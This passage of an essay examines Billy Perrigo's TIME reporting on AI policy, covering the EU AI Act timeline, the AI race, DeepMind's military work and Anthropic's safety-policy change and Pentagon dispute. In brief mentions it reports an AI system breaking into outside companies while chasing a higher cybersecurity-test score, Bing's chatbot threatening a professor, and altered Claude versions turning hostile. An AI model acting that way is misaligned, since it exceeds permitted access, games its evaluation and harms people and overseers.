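Article 6(3) is the closest match to OpenAI's request that lawmakers focus on uses with "a material impact" on a person's opportunities. It exempts Annex III systems that pose no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The exemption covers narrow procedural tasks, improvements to completed human work, and preparation for a later assessment. Help with a job description would probably qualify. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people, and a provider that relies on it must document its reasoning and register the system.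 "Material" is a common word in legal drafting, so the similar wording is weak evidence that OpenAI influenced the text.

The chapter on general-purpose AI was less favorable to OpenAI. Providers must document their models, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act adds duties for models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes when training takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Providers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. OpenAI had not requested any of this in the White Paper. The company avoided the high-risk label but became subject to rules that were not in the 2021 proposal.

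### Which duties apply in December 2026

The requirements for high-risk AI systems at the center of OpenAI's lobbying do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the Act, postponed them shortly before the first were due to start. The start date moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for Annex III uses such as hiring and education, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. In the official text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, lawmakers explained that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the bodies to oversee compliance.

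Other parts of the Act already apply, and the National Law Review warned companies not to mistake the delay for a general pause. The original bans took effect in February 2025, and the duties for general-purpose models followed in August 2025. Providers of models already on the market at that point have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026. OpenAI's *EU AI Act* help page lists the training-data summaries the company publishes under these rules.

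Two more rules took effect on December 2, 2026. One, announced in the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026), bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban does not cover general image generators with adequate safeguards. The other rule requires providers of generative systems released before August 2, 2026, to mark their output in a machine-readable format, ending a grace period for those systems. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fine for failing to mark output at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. OpenAI had suggested watermarking in 2022 as an alternative to the high-risk label.

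### Reporting on AI safety policy, 2024 to 2026

Perrigo's later policy stories dealt with larger risks than those in Annex III. *U.S. Must Move 'Decisively' to Avert 'Extinction-Level' Threat From AI* (Perrigo, 2024), published on March 11, 2024, revealed the findings of a report that the US State Department had commissioned for $250,000. Gladstone AI, the four-person company that wrote the report, warned that advanced AI could help people build catastrophic weapons or escape its developers' control. The company wanted Congress to outlaw training models with more than a set amount of computing power, perhaps just above what GPT-4 had required. It also urged the government to consider banning the release of powerful models' weights, the learned numbers needed to run a model, with jail as a possible penalty.

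Gladstone had spoken to more than 200 officials, experts and AI company workers. Their fears are evidence that people close to the technology were worried, but cannot establish how likely extinction is. The State Department commissioned the report, and a disclaimer on its first page made clear that this was not an endorsement. Gladstone had an interest in the subject, since it ran AI briefings for officials and recommended spending more on educating them. One co-author had left to start a political fundraising group for AI safety, which launched the day the report came out. TIME disclosed all of this.

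Greg Allen, an AI policy expert at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told Perrigo that the US government was "extremely unlikely" to adopt the computing limit. Gladstone conceded that a fixed limit could eventually fail to stop dangerous models, because as algorithms improve, developers need less computing power to reach the same capability. David Bader, a data scientist interviewed for TheStreet's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024), saw "a lot of hype" in the report but also real threats.

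In January 2025 Perrigo profiled the UK's AI Safety Institute in *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety*. The institute had recruited specialists to test advanced models, including some not yet released. The main objection to relying on the institute was that companies gave it access voluntarily and it could not legally block a release.

Competition between countries makes such limits harder to impose. TIME (2025) published Perrigo's *Getting There First* in its September 8, 2025 issue. The article, reported from Paris, is about the dangers of a race between US and Chinese companies to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most tasks. *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, which appears to be the online version, describes how Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened a professor. The threats were empty, but the AI researcher Connor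 Leahy worried about what a far more intelligent system might do if its makers could not control it either. The episode shows that Microsoft released a chatbot it did not fully control, but not that competition with China was the reason.

Critics writing in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, also reject the idea of an AI race that a country must win at all costs. They note that American politicians and lobbyists have used competition with China to argue against regulation. Senator Ted Cruz, for example, said the United States should "outrace them in innovation" and avoid European-style rules. Perrigo was warning about the race, but describing AI development as a race can still make slowing down look like losing.

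His article of June 23, 2026, *Can the Cold War Teach Us How to Slow Down AI?*, took up that problem. According to TIME's summary, AI developers keep racing because none of them trusts its rivals to slow down. New technology might let each side check what the others are doing, much as inspections supported nuclear agreements. In August, Perrigo (2026) followed up with *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, about engineers working on such technology.

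*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report, supports the idea. It concludes that even under pessimistic assumptions about the technology and the politics, countries that made a serious effort could verify compliance with AI rules in data centers within a few years, partly by installing specialized hardware there.

The Cold War comparison has limits. Nuclear inspectors can estimate how long a country would need to enrich enough uranium for a bomb, and schedule their visits accordingly. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* explains that AI offers no comparable estimate, because capabilities can improve unexpectedly and computations leave no physical trace. Even nuclear inspections caused disputes. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws warnings for AI from the 1963 talks on a comprehensive nuclear test ban, in which the United States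 and the Soviet Union could not agree on the number of annual inspections.

Support for a slowdown grew soon after the June article. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that an AI system had broken into outside companies, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said OpenAI had paused its model training because of the incident, and that companies might "have to pace the rate of AI development". By mid-September the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies had made new commitments on slowing down. Experts assessed these commitments in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026).

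China called the proposal a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. China's opposition is the most serious difficulty for the approach Perrigo described. Monitoring hardware could show whether a country was keeping an agreement, but China would first have to sign one and let inspectors or their equipment into its data centers.

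## Reporting from inside DeepMind and Anthropic, 2023 to 2026

Perrigo investigated Sama and OpenAI mainly through documents and workers who spoke without their employers' permission. His profiles of AI executives are access reporting, which depends on interviews or visits that the company agrees to give. Two are of Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI lab, DeepMind, and a third is of Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot.

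### Demis Hassabis in 2023 and 2025

Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in London, and Google bought it in 2014 for about $500 million. Perrigo first interviewed him in November 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. TIME published Perrigo's profile of him, *DeepMind's CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He's Urging Caution*, on January 12, 2023. "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things," Hassabis said. He compared some people in the field to experimentalists who do not realize they are holding dangerous material.

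Perrigo compared this advice with what DeepMind had done. In early 2022 the lab published Chinchilla, research showing how to build more capable models with the same computing power. Hassabis said DeepMind's internal ethics board had discussed whether publishing it would be unethical, because less careful companies could use it too. DeepMind went ahead, partly because "we weren't the only people to know".

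In the profile, Perrigo also asked who could stop Google from misusing DeepMind's work. DeepMind had published "red lines" against uses such as weapons and surveillance, and Hassabis said he had turned down a bigger offer from Facebook partly because Google accepted his conditions. But neither DeepMind nor Google's parent company, Alphabet, had disclosed any legal power to enforce them. Hassabis would not confirm that the independent ethics board rumored to be part of the sale existed, because it was "all confidential". When Perrigo asked Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, what would happen if someone crossed a red line, she said, "We haven't had that issue yet."

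The second profile, *Demis Hassabis Is Preparing for AI's Endgame* (Perrigo, 2025), appeared in April 2025, when TIME named Hassabis one of its 100 most influential people. By then, Google was selling DeepMind's AI to militaries, including Israel's. In a longer interview published on April 27, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025), Perrigo asked whether Hassabis had compromised on military use for the chance to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which needs computing power that only a few companies have.

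"No, I don't think so," Hassabis answered. He said the world had become much more dangerous and that nobody could take the success of democratic values for granted. He added that anyone could now use capable open models for any purpose. He said DeepMind would focus its own government work on areas where it was the best in the world, such as cyber defense and biosecurity.

The first of these is a serious reason for changing a policy. The point about open models is weaker, because Google does not release the weights of its most powerful models. Hassabis also said that "nothing's changed about our principles", which he summarized as requiring that benefits substantially outweigh the risk of harm. That is hard to accept, because a ban on military use is a different rule from one that allows it when the expected benefits are large enough.

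Perrigo concluded that if Hassabis could not hold his red line while AGI was distant, he might compromise further as it came closer. This assumes that the decision was Hassabis's to make. Perrigo's articles describe the 2014 promise as a contractual ban, and Hassabis did not dispute this. But none of the articles quotes the contract, so it is unclear whether DeepMind could have enforced the ban after Google restructured the company.

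The 2023 profile gave no date for AGI. In 2025 Hassabis expected it in five to ten years. That was later than the forecasts of Sam Altman, who expected it during Donald Trump's presidency, and Amodei, who said it could come as early as 2026. Their forecasts differ partly because they define AGI differently. OpenAI defines it as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Hassabis wanted a system with all human cognitive abilities, and suggested testing whether it could have discovered general relativity from what Einstein knew.

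He had also shifted his emphasis from how individual companies behave to how countries cooperate. In 2022 he urged competitors to be careful, but in 2025 he said his main worry was the lack of international standards.

### The DeepMind workers' letter

In August 2024, between the two profiles, TIME published Perrigo's story that nearly 200 DeepMind workers, about 5% of the staff, had signed a letter asking Google to drop its contracts with military organizations. He had a copy of the letter, dated May 16, and had spoken to five people with knowledge of the matter.

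The letter did not name a specific military, but it linked to an April report in TIME that Google had a direct contract to supply cloud computing and AI to Israel's Ministry of Defense. It asked DeepMind's leaders to investigate whether militaries and weapons makers were using Google Cloud, cut off any military users from DeepMind technology, and set up a body to keep such customers out in the future. Four people told Perrigo that three months later Google had done none of this.

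Google replied that it followed its published ethics policy, the AI Principles. It said its contract with the Israeli government, Project Nimbus, was for ministries using its commercial cloud and was not aimed at "highly sensitive, classified, or military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence services". The workers had already objected to this wording in their letter because it did not deny that the technology enabled violence or surveillance. Google staff told TIME that the company had limited insight into how government customers used its systems. If so, Google might be unable to tell whether a customer was breaking its rules.

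At a June staff meeting, Ibrahim said DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance, according to notes that Perrigo reviewed. The workers were asking about Google Cloud's sales, but the promise covered DeepMind's own work.

The workers' claim that military contracts broke the AI Principles was only partly right. As Perrigo pointed out, the principles ruled out weapons but not military customers, and they allowed some harmful technologies if the benefits were much greater than the harm. He also reported that the independent ethics board Hassabis had refused to discuss in 2022 met only once before Google replaced it with those principles. One employee told TIME that military work "isn't really our decision any more".

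Google removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance from its website in February 2025. In April 2026 it agreed to let the US Department of Defense use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", according to *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026). More than 600 Google employees signed a letter against the deal.

In May, DeepMind workers in London asked Google to recognize two unions. Members of one, the Communication Workers Union, voted 98% in favor of the request, though Nolan notes that DeepMind's wider staff had not voted. Recognition would cover about 1,000 people. The workers wanted Google to restore the pledge, create an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. Google said it valued "constructive dialogue" and that the process was at an early stage.

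### Dario Amodei and the question of competition

Amodei and six senior colleagues resigned from OpenAI in late 2020 and founded Anthropic in early 2021. Perrigo profiled Amodei in May 2024, after spending three days at Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters and interviewing him and nine senior employees. The profile opens in the summer of 2022, when Anthropic had finished training the first Claude but held it back for more safety testing. About three months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT. The delay probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. "I suspect it was the right thing to do," Amodei said, "but it's not totally clear-cut."

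In *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo asked whether such a company could survive competition without giving up its principles. Amodei's answer was a "race to the top", in which Anthropic would adopt safety rules and pressure rivals to match them. The main example was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first issued in September 2023, which covers how the company manages catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI and DeepMind later published similar policies.

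Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it can weigh a social mission against profit. A trust whose members own no shares was due to choose three of the company's five directors by November 2024. Perrigo noted that this structure still left power with "a small, unaccountable group".

He also described the financial pressure on Anthropic. Claude 3 had cost between $30 million and $300 million to train, and Amodei expected the most advanced models of 2024 to cost about $1 billion. On that trend, the next generation would cost about $10 billion. Investors who supplied such sums might demand changes, and selling Claude more aggressively would add to the commercial pressure. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an AI research organization, warned that voluntary commitments "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive". Other critics said building such powerful models intensified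 the AI race, whatever Anthropic's intentions.

Amodei acknowledged the limits of his plan in a longer version of the interview, TIME's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on Being an Underdog* (2024). He hoped that strong evidence of danger might persuade the world to stop, but said that halting "a very powerful economic train" was possible only briefly and in extraordinary circumstances.

### The February 2026 change to Anthropic's safety policy

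Less than two years later, Anthropic changed the policy that Amodei had held up as a model. TIME published Perrigo's exclusive, *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, on February 24, 2026.

The 2023 policy set capability thresholds. If a model reached one, Anthropic would stop training it unless the company could be sure its safeguards were adequate. This rule applied regardless of what competitors did, except in extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly.

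The new policy dropped the binding commitment to pause. Anthropic now promises to "delay" development only if its leaders believe both that the company is ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. It also promises to publish more about its models' risks and to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts.

The headline is accurate, since the promise to pause was the old policy's central commitment, but on its own it could wrongly suggest that Anthropic had given up the whole RSP. The most important change is the condition about being ahead. The new policy would not require Anthropic to delay if it judged the risk of catastrophe to be high but thought a rival was in front.

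Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave TIME two reasons. He said it had been "naive" to think the company could identify bright lines between danger and safety, and that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a board member defended the greater flexibility as an alternative to the company tying itself "to the mast".

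Kaplan denied that the change was a capitulation. His scientific argument partly supports him, because a fixed threshold is of little use if nobody can measure whether a model has crossed it. But uncertainty about danger could also justify more caution, and it does not explain why the duty to delay should depend on a rival's position. Only the argument about competition explains that. It resembles Hassabis's reason for publishing Chinchilla, and it describes the pressure Strait had warned about.

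Kaplan's decision may still have been reasonable, since a pause by one company might achieve little if others carried on. But it means the RSP had failed to protect Anthropic from competition in the way Amodei had hoped.

Chris Painter, policy director of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, had reviewed a draft. He liked the emphasis on public risk reporting but worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually and never reach a point that clearly required a halt.

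Anthropic later withheld a model from the public, giving Claude Mythos only to selected partners for cybersecurity work in April 2026. The decision shows the company can still accept commercial costs without a binding pledge. However, limiting a release is a narrower step than the development pause the old policy required, because a company can keep training models and using them internally.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

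On the day the exclusive appeared, Amodei was at the Pentagon, refusing to give way on a different set of limits. Perrigo and his colleague Harry Booth covered that dispute in *The Most Disruptive Company in the World*, which TIME published online on March 11, 2026, and later as a cover story. Booth had already spent three days at Anthropic's headquarters for an article about how the company was using Claude to speed up its own research. Booth explains in *Behind my first TIME cover* that when the dispute became public, he and Perrigo called defense officials and people familiar with both sides of the negotiations.

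Claude was the first advanced AI model the US government cleared for classified work. In fall 2025 the Pentagon began seeking to change Anthropic's contract to allow "all lawful use". Anthropic accepted most of the changes but insisted that Claude not control fully autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans.

These limits were narrower than they may sound. Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons because Claude was not yet reliable enough to operate them, and it did not object to lawful mass surveillance of foreigners. On domestic surveillance, it was concerned that the government could buy large amounts of commercial data and use AI to compile detailed files on people's private lives.

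Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a deadline of February 27. Shortly before it passed, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the US is not known to have applied to an American company before. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal that evening, and Anthropic sued the government on March 9.

Perrigo and Booth reported conflicting accounts of how the talks failed, with no recording or transcript to settle the matter. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the trouble started when an Anthropic executive called Palantir, a defense contractor, to ask whether the military had used Claude in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael feared that Anthropic might switch off its model during a future operation. A former Trump administration official close to Anthropic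 said a Palantir employee had raised the subject on a routine call, and that Anthropic's questions had not suggested disapproval.

In a leaked memo, Amodei told staff that the administration disliked Anthropic because it had not donated to Trump or given him "dictator-style praise". Michael called this "a total fabrication" and said he could not run a department of three million people on "exceptions that I can't imagine or fathom".

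TIME published the full transcript of its interview with Michael on the same day as the article, under the title *The Pentagon's Side of the Anthropic Battle*, so readers could check whether the article had treated him fairly. He also made his case elsewhere. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reported his account of how defense leaders realized they depended on Anthropic, and SecurityWeek quoted him as wanting a supplier who was "not going to wig out in the middle".

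The strongest new evidence in the cover story was a letter to the chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, which TIME reviewed. It showed that the Pentagon had also invoked a second law, which could let other agencies exclude Anthropic from their contracts. Anthropic had said publicly that the designation applied only to military contracts, so the threat to its business could be wider than it had described.

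In the first rulings, one court stopped the government from enforcing a ban on Claude, while an appeals court let the Pentagon's blacklisting stand during the lawsuit, Quartz reported.

*A Tale of Two Anthropics*, published on May 22, contrasts the company's message to developers, whom it encourages to build faster with Claude, with the message about AI that it wants policymakers to hear. Perrigo's cover story had already described a similar conflict among the staff. Deep Ganguli, who leads Anthropic's research on AI's effects on society, said of the company's warnings about job losses, "It feels like we might be speaking out of both sides of our mouths."

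### What access gives a reporter, and what it costs

A remark like Ganguli's is hard to get without access, because outsiders can compare a company's products with its public warnings but cannot easily learn whether its own researchers see a contradiction. Access also let Perrigo describe DeepMind's debate over Chinchilla and report that Anthropic delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet for ten days in February 2025 because a test suggested the model might help terrorists make biological weapons.

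The drawback of this access is that companies choose which stories to tell. Anthropic's delays in 2022 and 2025 both make it look careful, and the accounts of them come largely from its own staff. Booth publicly thanked an Anthropic press officer for "a willingness to provide deep access", while adding that she had never avoided hard questions. A reporter who wants further access has a reason to stay on good terms with press officers.

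Companies can also influence when a story appears. In May 2025, TIME published and then temporarily removed an article revealing safety precautions for Claude 4 Opus, which Anthropic had not yet announced. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* suggested that someone had mixed up time zones, which would fit an agreement to hold the article until a set time. Such agreements are common in journalism, but they let the company time coverage to match its own announcement.

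The media newsletter Breaker criticized the 2026 cover story for championing Anthropic and for omitting a detail about Booth's career before TIME. The first complaint has some basis, since the article calls Anthropic's revenues "a rocket ship" and opens with the ten-day delay. But it also says that the new RSP left the company "far less constrained", reports experiments in which altered versions of Claude became hostile, and cites detractors who saw "hubris" in Anthropic's belief that it could manage the risks.

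Perrigo depended less on access because he combined it with other sources. He asked Hassabis about DeepMind workers' concerns over military use less than a year after reporting their letter. In the same interview, when Hassabis said AI would create "radical abundance", Perrigo replied that this did not address inequality, because people could still compete for wealth and land.

TIME has business ties to two of the companies he covers. Its owner, Marc Benioff, is chief executive of Salesforce, an investor in Anthropic. TIME disclosed this in the 2024 profile, the 2026 cover story, and an entry on Amodei for its list of influential people in AI. TIME also has a licensing and technology agreement that gives OpenAI access to the magazine's archives.

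Neither tie has visibly softened Perrigo's reporting. The exclusive on the RSP damaged Anthropic's reputation for safety, which is one of its main selling points. The cover story reported Altman's admission that OpenAI's Pentagon deal had looked "opportunistic" and legal experts' doubts about its safeguards. Perrigo published his two OpenAI investigations in 2023, before TIME signed the licensing agreement, so they can't show whether the agreement affected his reporting.

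Influence over what TIME covers would be harder to detect. The 2024 profile coincided with TIME naming Anthropic one of the year's 100 most influential companies. The honor benefited Anthropic, in which the business of TIME's owner, Benioff, had invested. Nothing in these articles suggests that Benioff influenced that choice, but readers cannot rule it out from the articles alone.
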